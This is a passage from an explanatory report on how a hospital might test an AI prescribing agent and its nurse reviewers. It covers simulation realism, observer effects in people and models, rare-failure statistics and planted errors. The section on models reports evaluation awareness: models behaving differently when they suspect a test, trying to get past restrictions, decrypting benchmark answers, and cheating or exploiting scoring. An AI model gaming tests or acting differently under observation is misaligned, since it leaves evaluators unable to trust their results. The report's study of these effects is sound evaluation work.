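Almost all of these are functional. The bed linen and the colour of the walls would make little difference to how a nurse checks a prescription. Physical details matter when they change what people can do, as the glass wall in Rochester did by blocking sound.

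Even the features that are easiest to simulate require some information from the real hospital. It takes a programmer only minutes to add a delay, but someone has to measure whether the live system takes two seconds or forty. Access rights also have to match the real hospital's. A test system that gave the software access to everything would have hidden the gaps that cardiologists noticed in the Veterans Affairs scribes' notes.

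Interruptions are easy to add but may have little effect on their own. Marcilly and colleagues' participants made no more errors in the room with alarms, possibly because reading the monitor took little time. A longer task, such as checking a long list of medicines, leaves more opportunity to lose track. Competing tasks probably matter more, and the AI simulations described earlier seldom included them. The intensive-care experiment at Imperial, for example, gave doctors one patient at a time, although its scripted nurse voiced some disagreement.

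Consequences are the hardest thing to reproduce. A manager could review each nurse's decisions afterwards, which would give nurses a reason to be careful but might make them more careful than on an ordinary shift. The doubts about saved data in the Danish hospital suggest that some worries arise only when a patient could be harmed. The hospital would have to look for those worries in a supervised pilot.

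### What the hospital gives up for more realism

Each addition leaves less money for sessions. Kjeldskov and colleagues spent about half of their 34 laboratory hours on planning and setting up, and the other half on six nurses. If additional nurses had taken the same time as the first six, the 65 hours spent at the hospital would have paid for about 17 nurses in the laboratory:

(65 − 17) ÷ (17 ÷ 6) ≈ 17

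A more elaborate test therefore has to reveal something that 11 more nurses in a simpler one would not.

Realism also gives the organisers less control. If they let nurses work as usual, the nurses may not use some features, as happened with note-taking in Denmark. If two nurses face different interruptions, the hospital can't easily tell whether the agent or the phone caused the slower response.

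Scoring also becomes harder. For Marcilly and colleagues' short scenarios, two anaesthetists could agree in advance on acceptable answers. Niu and colleagues couldn't do this for many of their real tasks, because a user who asks for a presentation could be happy with any of several versions. They used checklists for explicit requirements and a language model to judge quality, which adds another possible source of error. A discharge prescription has fewer acceptable versions than a presentation, but doctors can still disagree about a dose.

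Realistic data are often private. The Danish researchers were not allowed to film patients, so they recorded only the device's screen. Niu and colleagues started from anonymised sessions, but reviewers still had to check for personal details, passwords and confidential files. They discarded tasks when they couldn't recover an essential file or remove a privacy risk, which could make the remaining tasks tidier than ordinary work. A hospital that removed its most sensitive or confusing records from a simulation would have the same problem.

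### How far a cheap test can go

Advocates of simple tests can point out that tests using an office and some screenshots exposed as many severe errors as tests in a fully equipped room. Developers can run simple tests while the design is still easy to change, repeat them after every change, and afford to invite more people. Simple tests can also reveal overreliance. Lyell and colleagues' X-ray experiment, which began as a student research project, used an online platform and open-source image viewers, and it showed that medical students did worse when the AI was wrong. The researchers argue that a simulation needs only the essentials of a decision, such as the patient's complaint and an X-ray that the user can enlarge.

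Organisers cannot easily know before a test which details are essential. If they already suspect that nurses will misread a dose, they can test this with a dose written on paper. But they may not suspect that the draft will arrive after the nurse has spoken to the patient, or that staff will enter everything twice because they doubt the agent has saved it. *Let us to the TWISST; Plan, Simulate, Study and Act*, a paper on hospital simulation, argues that low-fidelity sessions reflect how people imagine the work, and that finding complicated hazards requires simulations closer to how they actually do it. The paper does not compare two levels of realism to test this, but the near-live consultations and the Danish ward both support it.

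Marcilly and colleagues suggest using simple tests earlier and more often, though they do not recommend replacing realistic tests either. Developers of the prescribing agent could show nurses draft prescriptions on paper while still designing the screen, then use the mock ward for a version that has passed the simple tests. If the hospital could afford only a few additions to a plain room, a second patient needing attention and a delay measured on the live system would probably reveal more than a mannequin.

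## How being watched changes people and models

Nurses on a mock ward know they are in a test, however realistic the ward is, and the model may also detect that it is being tested. People often work more carefully when they know someone is checking, though how much more varies widely. Models can also behave differently in tests, but their behavior doesn't always improve.

### The Hawthorne lighting experiments

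Many researchers call the observer effect the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where Western Electric made telephone equipment. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the artificial light in rooms where women assembled switches and wound coils, and recorded their output. In the textbook account, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women were responding to the attention.

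Nobody formally analysed the records of the Hawthorne plant's lighting experiments when they were made, and later writers assumed they no longer existed. The economists Levitt and List eventually found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and concluded in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009) that the textbook pattern is fictional. Output did jump when the lighting changed, but the engineers made every change on a Monday, and output was always very low on Saturdays. It jumped just as much on Mondays when the engineers did not change the lighting.

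The second year of the experiments also fits the textbook account poorly. Output in the one room still in the experiment peaked at about 20% above the original level, but output also rose substantially in the two rooms that had dropped out, and it fell in all three during the summer.

Levitt and List did find hints of a weaker effect. Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, even after allowing for long-term trends. This difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. The workers also seemed to respond more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers controlled and announced, than to changes in daylight. But a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

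### Hand washing in front of an auditor

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 later studies that set out to measure the effect directly, almost all in health research. Some tested whether answering questions about a behaviour changed it, and others tested whether being observed did. Twelve found a statistically significant effect and five clearly found none.

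Fourteen of the studies measured whether people did something or not, and their combined odds ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). In the eight studies of people who were observed or knew they were being studied, the odds ratio was 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41). If half of an unobserved group does something, an odds ratio of 1.21 means about 55% of an observed group will do it. The five randomised trials in the calculation had a combined odds ratio of only 1.06, which could be due to chance. McCambridge and colleagues argue that there is no single Hawthorne effect to estimate, because the result depends so much on the task and setting.

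Hand washing in hospitals shows how large the effect can be. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley and colleagues (2014) used an electronic system that recorded every use of soap or hand rub in two hospital units for eight months and tracked the auditors who checked hand hygiene.

| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In the auditor's sight | 3.75 |
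| Out of the auditor's sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| One to five minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| In the auditor's sight, but measured a week earlier | 1.07 |

The rise came after the auditors arrived, so they had not just happened to come at busy times. It occurred only in the hallways where staff could see the auditors, with no significant change inside patients' rooms.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar pattern in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. When human observers were present, they recorded staff cleaning their hands on 64.7% of required occasions, and electronic sensors recorded 70.6%. With no observer present, the sensors recorded 40.3%. Some of that drop may have another cause, because the sensors also ran at night.

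People in a control group may also behave differently because they are being watched. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* describes a French trial with 10,597 patients, in which posters and leaflets in waiting rooms did not persuade more people to get a flu vaccine. Vaccination rose by about 3% from the previous year both with and without the posters, while it fell by 2.4% across the district. The researchers suspected that taking part in the trial had changed what happened in both groups. If so, the comparison between the groups was fair, but neither group's vaccination rate was typical. A test in a mock ward could likewise show correctly which of two agents is safer, but make both look safer than they are.

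### How airlines observe normal flights

Airlines have spent decades trying to observe pilots without changing what they do. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, a manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization, explains that simulator sessions are not enough because they lack the schedule pressure that pilots have to balance against safety on real flights. Without that pressure, pilots follow every procedure.

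In a line operations safety audit, or LOSA, a trained observer rides in the cockpit's spare seat on ordinary flights and notes what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. The method grew out of a project at Delta Air Lines in 1994. Delta wanted to know whether pilots used what they had learned in a teamwork course once they were back at work. Its developers, Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, worried that pilots would "fake good performance", and they describe several safeguards against it:

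- Observers leave out names, dates and flight numbers.
- Crews can refuse, in which case the observer takes another flight and asks no questions.
- The airline and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations to discipline a pilot.
- Most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline.

If many crews refuse to be observed, the airline should suspend the audit, because refusals suggest that pilots don't trust it. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) adds that an airline should wait at least a year after a major accident before an audit, because pilots would be unusually sensitive to observation during that time.

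The evidence that these safeguards work is encouraging but indirect. By 2013, observers had recorded more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that they noted at least one deliberate breach of procedure, such as doing a checklist from memory, on 49% of those flights. Crews sometimes discussed the breach in front of the observer, which pilots would presumably have avoided if they were acting for the observer's benefit.

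Pilots may break more rules when nobody is watching, so the true rate of rule-breaking could be well above 49%. In *State of the art LOSA*, a study for the French civil aviation authority, Moulin, Joseph and Claquin criticise LOSA for not accounting for observation bias when analysing its results. They also doubt that an observer can tell a deliberate breach from a mistake without talking to the pilots afterwards, a step LOSA does not include.

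Flight recorders could provide a better check. LOSA observers saw an unstable approach to landing on 4% of flights, and recorders can detect unstable approaches on flights without an observer. If the rate on those flights were similar, airlines could be more confident that crews fly normally when observed. None of these accounts of LOSA includes such a comparison.

### Which way the bias goes on the mock ward

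Nurses on the mock ward will probably check the agent's drafts more carefully than they would unobserved, so the hospital would underestimate how much they over-rely on the agent. Hand washing is a reasonable precedent. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three things that affect how much observation changes a behaviour: how many opportunities there are to observe it, how rarely people normally do it, and how easy it is to do. Observation could have a large effect on prescription checks, since a nurse may see dozens of drafts in a shift, may often skip the check, and can open the patient's chart with one click.

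This is still an inference, because nobody seems to have compared how carefully staff check an AI system's output when watched and unwatched. The bias could also go the other way. A common explanation of observer effects is that people do what they think the researcher wants. Nurses may approve more of the agent's drafts if they believe the hospital has already chosen it and wants it to succeed, or hurry if they think the organisers care mainly about speed. The hospital should therefore say as little as possible about what it hopes to find.

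Volunteers who want to be helpful may also rate the agent more highly than it deserves. The Madrid doctors gave high ratings to a copilot that may have drawn them towards its mistakes, which is another reason to record what people do as well as what they say.

### What software developers believed and what METR measured

People can misjudge an AI tool even when they have no reason to be polite. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They believed that AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

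The developers were doing real work, so this was a field trial, not a simulation. Its estimate of AI's effect is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
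| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers these figures unreliable. Many developers had come to depend on AI and changed how they took part because they knew the trial might require them to work without it. Some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks AI would have helped most, and METR expects the true benefit to be larger than it measured.

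In METR's May 2026 survey, people's median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. The returning developers in the trial took 18% less time with AI, which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. Exaggeration may not explain the whole gap, because the survey covered different people at a later date and the trial had lost the tasks most favourable to AI. But METR gives reasons to doubt the survey answers. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speed, gave lower estimates than any other group of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

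A hospital could have the same problem during a pilot. If the nurses who like the agent most refuse to work control shifts without it, the comparison will cover only nurses who care little either way. The hospital would need to record who declined and why.

### How researchers measure a model's suspicion

A model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as a patient's name that looks invented or a situation that makes misbehaving suspiciously easy. Researchers look for this evaluation awareness in what the model writes, including its reasoning before it answers, and in its internal activity. They can also change the clues in a prompt and see whether the model behaves differently.

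By 2025, several teams had found that models could tell tests from ordinary use. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), one team found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often identified their purpose.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probe worked to some extent in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 where it worked best, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it does not prove that they recognize a test, because the prompts could also differ in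 style or subject.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report it published with the model in November 2026, includes a measure of whether the model's belief that it was being tested affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which help translate a model's internal activity into something people can read, to review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model treated the situation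 as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice.

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures don't measure the share of conversations in which the model said it suspected a test, and because they come from audits, they don't show how often it would mistake real work for a test. The critic mainly complains that the card barely estimates how suspicion changed the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaved better in those 43% of transcripts, the audit made it look safer than it is, but if it was only playing along with what it took to be fiction, the audit may have made it look worse.

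A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also spoil an ordinary benchmark. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers instead of finding them through research.

### How models behave when they suspect a test

OpenAI found that, surprisingly, models behave worse when they think someone is testing them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long safety tests and in comparable live use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests.

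The gaps seem to come from what the models thought the test was for. They were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompts, telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might well try to get past a restriction it would respect at work.

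An outside experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an artificial setting that tempted them to cheat on a task. When a line was added to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

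The two results may be compatible, because the added line not only announced a test but also hinted that it was about behaviour, and Hsu and Arnesen found that information about a test's purpose was what mattered. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls the findings tentative. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of the obvious traps, but it exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. A developer who tested it only with traps would have overestimated its honesty.

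### When the nurse and the model both change

On the mock ward, a dangerous prescription gets through only if the agent makes a mistake and the nurse misses it. If the two are independent:

dangerous approvals = share of drafts with a dangerous error × share of those errors that the nurse misses

The table uses invented numbers. On a real ward, the nurse properly checks 60% of drafts and spots 90% of the errors in them, so she misses 46% of all errors. On the mock ward, she properly checks 90% of drafts and misses 19% of all errors. The agent may make fewer or more errors when it suspects a test.

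| | Real ward | Mock ward, more careful agent | Mock ward, less careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a dangerous error | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| Errors the nurse misses | 46% | 19% | 19% |
| Dangerous approvals per 10,000 drafts | 184 | 38 | 152 |

In the middle column, the agent's error rate is half its real value and the nurse's miss rate is less than half its real value. Multiplying the two makes the arrangement look almost five times as safe as it is. In the last column, the total is close to the truth, but only because two large errors nearly cancel out. A hospital that saw 152 would conclude that it needed a better agent, when its nurses' checking was the more serious problem.

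The two changes may also affect each other. A watched nurse might write to the agent in unusually complete and formal sentences, much as the trainees practising handoffs spoke more formally around the recorder. That could give the model another clue that the ward is staged. And if the agent remarks that a patient seems fictional, it will remind the nurse that nobody can get hurt.

### What might reduce these effects

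**Longer sessions** could give people time to get used to being observed. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the observer effect on hand hygiene was short-lived on inpatient wards, although it varied with the time and the auditor's location. Familiarity with the observers' intentions may matter as much as time. Flight Safety Digest's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) quotes a Continental Airlines manager who said that pilots welcomed observers more openly in later audits, after seeing earlier ones lead to improvements. Nobody seems to have tested whether nurses return to their usual way of checking an AI agent after an hour or a week of observation. If a model behaves differently when a session looks like a test, longer sessions would probably not help and could give it more clues.

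**Unobtrusive logging** has better support. The São Paulo sensors agreed fairly well with human observers and could also measure what staff did when the observers were gone. Such comparisons can be short. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, which used Wi-Fi-connected dispensers, ten observation periods over five weeks were enough to detect the effect. The prescribing agent's software could easily record how long a nurse took to approve a draft and whether she opened the chart, but not whether she read it. Even with no observer in the mock ward, everyone would still know it was a mock-up. The logs would be most useful if the hospital also collected them during the supervised pilot and compared the two sets.

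**Hidden seeded errors** would keep nurses from looking out for particular mistakes. The hospital would tell them in advance that it was withholding some details, ask for their consent, and explain everything afterwards. Because the organisers write the wrong drafts, a suspicious model could not affect this part of the test. The debriefing should wait until the last group has finished, or the first nurses will tell their colleagues. It should also ask whether and when the nurses suspected anything, which would give the hospital a rough measure of their evaluation awareness.

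Studies such as the Imperial and X-ray experiments have planted errors in AI advice, but none seems to have directly compared hidden errors with announced ones. Experience with secret auditors in hospitals suggests that concealment does not last. The observers in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* used a cover story and stayed for only 15 minutes at a time, because earlier work had found that staff cleaned their hands more often when observers stayed longer. Staff interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* said that nurses recognised auditors and warned each other to wash their hands. When hospitals used students as auditors, staff identified them after about a month.

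**Scenarios built from real work records** might be harder for a model to recognise as tests because they would include the abbreviations, gaps and irrelevant notes that an invented patient's chart usually lacks. This is plausible but apparently untested. A developer with access to the model's internal activity could check whether a probe still separates the scenarios from live prompts. The OpenAI study suggests also reading the agent's reasoning for wrong guesses about the purpose of the task. An agent that knows it is in a test but handles the prescription as it would a real one may be less of a problem than one that is unsure and guesses wrongly.

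Comparing the agent's error rates in the mock ward with those in a silent trial would show how much the mock ward had changed its behavior. In a silent trial, the agent works on live cases, so there should be no signs of staging. The rates could also differ because live records are messier, so the hospital would need to replay some of the trial's records in the mock ward's software, with permission and without names. If the agent then made more or fewer errors on identical records, the staging would be the likely cause.

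Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of safety tests with live use, which OpenAI has begun to track, is the closest thing to a trial of this method. It covers only the agent. The silent trial would have the same limit, because the nurses never see the drafts. The hospital would have to wait for the pilot's logs to find out how much the mock ward had changed the nurses' behavior.

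## How many sessions it takes to find a failure

Even if the nurses and the agent behaved on the mock ward exactly as they would at work, the hospital could miss a failure by running too few sessions. Makers of medical devices have long faced this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects many of them to test a device in simulated use with its intended users before selling it, and recommends at least 15 people from each user group. Fifteen people are enough to expose most common problems, but 15 sessions would probably miss a failure that occurs in one session in fifty.

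### What the FDA recommends

The recommendation comes from the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which is not legally binding. Manufacturers first list the critical tasks, those that could seriously harm someone if done wrongly or not at all. Intended users then carry out every critical task with the finished device, in realistic conditions. If dim light or several alarms at once could affect how people use the device, the test should include them.

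Two groups count separately if they do different tasks or differ in ways that affect how they use the device, so a device for both nurses and patients would need 15 of each. The manufacturer's own employees should not normally take part. Participants should not think aloud, because people don't do that in real use. After training, they should have a break of an hour, or sometimes days, before the test, since people forget some of what they learn.

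The FDA asks manufacturers to find the cause of each error that could do serious harm and, if possible, change the design to eliminate it. It does not ask for an error rate, which a test with fifteen people can't establish. In one of its invented examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient, and two others find the same screen confusing. That is enough reason for the manufacturer to redesign the screen and test it again.

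The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm. Staging these situations takes far fewer sessions than waiting for them to occur. For example, a hospital that wants to know what nurses do when a kidney test is missing can remove the test from every chart.

The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a consultancy, lists three changes, none of which concerns the number of participants: updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of a report template. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports no fundamental change in what the FDA expects of the final test. In May, the FDA (2026) had announced separate guidance on which human factors information manufacturers should submit.

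### The time-sheet study behind the figure

The FDA supports the figure of 15 with a study of office software, *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003). Faulkner tested 60 people on what Fox (2015) describes as a weekly time-sheet system. She then drew 100 random sets of users at each of several sizes and calculated what share of the known problems each set had found.

| Users in the set | Lowest share found | Average share found |
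|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Many testers had assumed that five users were enough. Human Factors International traces this rule to earlier projects in which each user had, on average, a 31% chance of running into a given problem. At that rate, five users would find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the problems. Faulkner's average for five users was close to that, but her worst set of five found only 55%.

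An average detection rate can also hide rare problems. Suppose half of a device's problems affect 60% of users each and the other half affect 2%. The average is 31%, but five users would find about 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall. Even fifteen users would find only about a quarter of the rare ones. The FDA acknowledges that the usual formulas assume every participant is equally likely to encounter a problem, and that this is not true in practice.

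Faulkner's percentages, including the 97%, also cover only the problems that her 60 users found in a time sheet. A problem that affects one user in 200 has only a 26% chance of affecting any of the 60, and a hospital agent may have many more of these rare problems than a time sheet does. The FDA calls 15 users a practical minimum and notes that some devices may need more.

### How record-system vendors tested their products

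To have their systems certified in the US, vendors of electronic health records had to test them with users and report the results. In *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*, Ratwani, Benda and colleagues (2015) examined the reports of 41 vendors and found that 63% had used fewer than the recommended 15 participants. Only 22% had used at least 15 with a clinical background. That background matters because an office worker can notice that a button is hard to see, but probably won't notice that a default dose is wrong for a child.

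The tests also reflected daily work less closely than their results suggested. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Digital Health* (2020) argues that high satisfaction scores in certification tests probably reflect very basic use, and that hospitals often customise a system so much that it is very different from the one the vendor tested. The Leapfrog results for prescribing software showed how much such local settings can matter. Vendors' scores did not improve overall, either. Healthcare Innovation's *Research* reports that usability scores fell for 44% of vendors from 2014 to 2015.

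The requirement may no longer exist. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing it in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation* (2026). The final rule in October cut 14 certification criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), possibly including this one.

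### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of sessions. The chance that it does not occur in a given session is 1 − *p*. If the sessions are independent, the chance that it occurs in none of *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

chance of seeing the failure at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 95% and solving for *n* gives the number of sessions in the last column.

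| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 15 sessions | Chance of seeing it in 100 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 79% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 26% | 87% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 3% | 18% | 1,497 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.6% | 4% | 7,488 |

These figures assume that the organisers notice the failure whenever it happens. If they notice it only half the time, a failure that occurs in one session in 50 is as hard to find as one that occurs in one session in 100.

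The same formula shows what a hospital can conclude when it finds nothing. After 100 sessions without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which 100 clean sessions would still happen 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If no session fails, dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives roughly the highest failure rate that testing can't rule out. AMIE's 100 completed conversations without a safety stop therefore could not rule out a rate of about 3%. A hospital could probably accept that rate for a confusing menu, but at the same rate, a hospital with 1,000 discharges a month might send 30 patients home with a tenfold overdose.

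### When the same nurses do several tasks

Few hospitals could spare 300 nurses, so the organisers might ask 30 nurses to check ten drafts each. These 300 checks would provide less information than checks by 300 different nurses, because a nurse who skims one draft will probably skim the next. If each person does *m* tasks, the usual correction is:

equivalent independent sessions = total tasks ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

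Here *ρ* is the within-user correlation. It is 0 if one nurse's results are no more alike than those of different nurses, and 1 if each nurse either catches everything or misses everything. With a correlation of 0.2:

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107

If none of the 300 checks failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.8%, compared with 1% for 300 independent checks. Each additional draft per nurse would add less information than the one before. With this correlation, 30 nurses could never provide more information than 150 independent sessions, however many drafts they checked. A hundred nurses checking three drafts each would provide as much as about 214 independent sessions.

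The correlation of 0.2 is only an example, and a hospital would have to estimate its own from its results. Reusing the same patients causes a similar problem. If all 30 nurses check the same ten drafts, the hospital learns a lot about those drafts but little about how nurses would handle the next hundred.

### What planted errors add

Seeded errors make rare failures easier to study by splitting them into two parts. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in one drug order in 500, and pharmacists check every order. In a simulation, they catch 80% of the errors that the organisers have planted. The share of orders that get through with a dangerous error is then:

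1/500 × (1 − 0.80) = 1/2,500

The hospital would need 7,488 orders to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such order directly. With planted errors, it can measure the two parts separately. It can estimate the agent's error rate by running the agent on thousands of past orders with known answers, without pharmacists on a mock ward. If it then plants an error in one order in 20, the pharmacists will face 100 errors in 2,000 orders. It would take about 50,000 orders for the agent to make 100 errors on its own.

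The result is still a rough estimate. If the pharmacists caught 80 of the 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 71% to 87%. Between one in 3,800 and one in 1,700 orders would then contain an error that the pharmacists missed. These ranges assume that the agent's error rate is known exactly and that each catch is independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

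### Why people miss rare errors

A bigger problem is that people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of those misses may have been accidental responses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and often realise their mistake a moment later. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. A pharmacist who can reopen an order also has a chance to correct this kind of mistake.

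Professionals doing slower, more serious work also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' normal screening work, a few at a time, so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 mammograms as a single set, in which half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The second reading took place outside normal work, so the change of setting may explain part of the difference.

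If pharmacists' misses rose in the same proportion, from 20% to 50%, one order in 1,000 would be wrong and get through, instead of one in 2,500. Checking an order is different from searching an image, so the increase could be smaller or larger. Pharmacists still seem likely to miss more errors when errors are rare, because a pharmacist who has approved 400 correct orders in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

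The calculation also assumes that the agent's own errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones. They could well be harder to catch, because an agent is more likely to go wrong with complicated patients, whose orders pharmacists also find difficult, and because organisers tend to plant errors they would recognise themselves.

A hospital could check how much rarity matters by planting errors at two rates, such as one in 10 orders for some pharmacists and one in 50 for others. If the second group catches a smaller share, the catch rate in real use is probably lower still. The hospital could also follow the mammogram study and plant a few errors during the supervised pilot, provided the software stops those orders before they reach a patient.

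### Qualifying the agent and its reviewers together

What reaches the patient depends on both the agent and the people checking it, so a hospital could set one target for the two together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026), by a team mostly at the company Scale AI, proposes a method for this. An organisation chooses how reliable the work has to be. The method then looks for the cheapest level of human checking that meets that target, and tests the arrangement on cases it has not used before.

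They tried the method on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records. One question asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers above a certain level of confidence went straight through, and the others were meant for a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

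reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers used 375 of the cases to choose a confidence level for each system. They then applied those levels, unchanged, to the other 375, because a level usually looks better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. An arrangement qualified only if its lower 95% bound reached the 76% target.

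| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half of cases | 72.8% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Answers sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% | 10.9% |
| Estimated reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% | 76.2% |
| Lower 95% bound | 79.7% | 82.6% | 72.5% |
| Qualified at 76% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% | None |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Claude Sonnet 5, even though the two would have scored the same on a benchmark, because Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. GLM-5.2 was the most accurate of the three, but its estimate was so close to the target that 375 cases were too few to confirm that it qualified. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only if a reviewer checked every answer, which defeats the purpose of using it.

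No reviewers took part in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, and they make clear that every result depends on this. Real reviewers might do worse, since they would receive the cases that the system was least sure about. If they could see its answer, they might also follow its mistakes, as the doctors in the copilot study may have done. According to the last row of the table, reviewers working with GPT-5.4 would have to succeed at least 80.5% of the time. A hospital could check whether its reviewers do by running a simulation with planted errors.

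The target was also far less strict than a hospital would accept for prescriptions. A stricter target needs more cases, because even if all 375 had gone well, the failure rate could still have been as high as 0.8%. Repeating the same cases would not help, and Chatrath and colleagues don't count repeated runs as new evidence. They also call for new testing whenever the model, its tools or the mix of cases changes significantly. A hospital whose supplier updates the agent every few months would have to budget for repeated rounds of testing.

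Saved answers are enough for this kind of test only if people step in after the agent has finished. If a nurse can correct the agent halfway through a task, the correction changes what the agent does next, so the hospital would have to run the test with real or simulated people. Chatrath and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Testing on real cases under the EU AI Act

Some failures are too rare to find in any simulation a hospital could afford, so they will appear only in real work. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. It defines this as temporary testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, which excludes tests in a mock ward.

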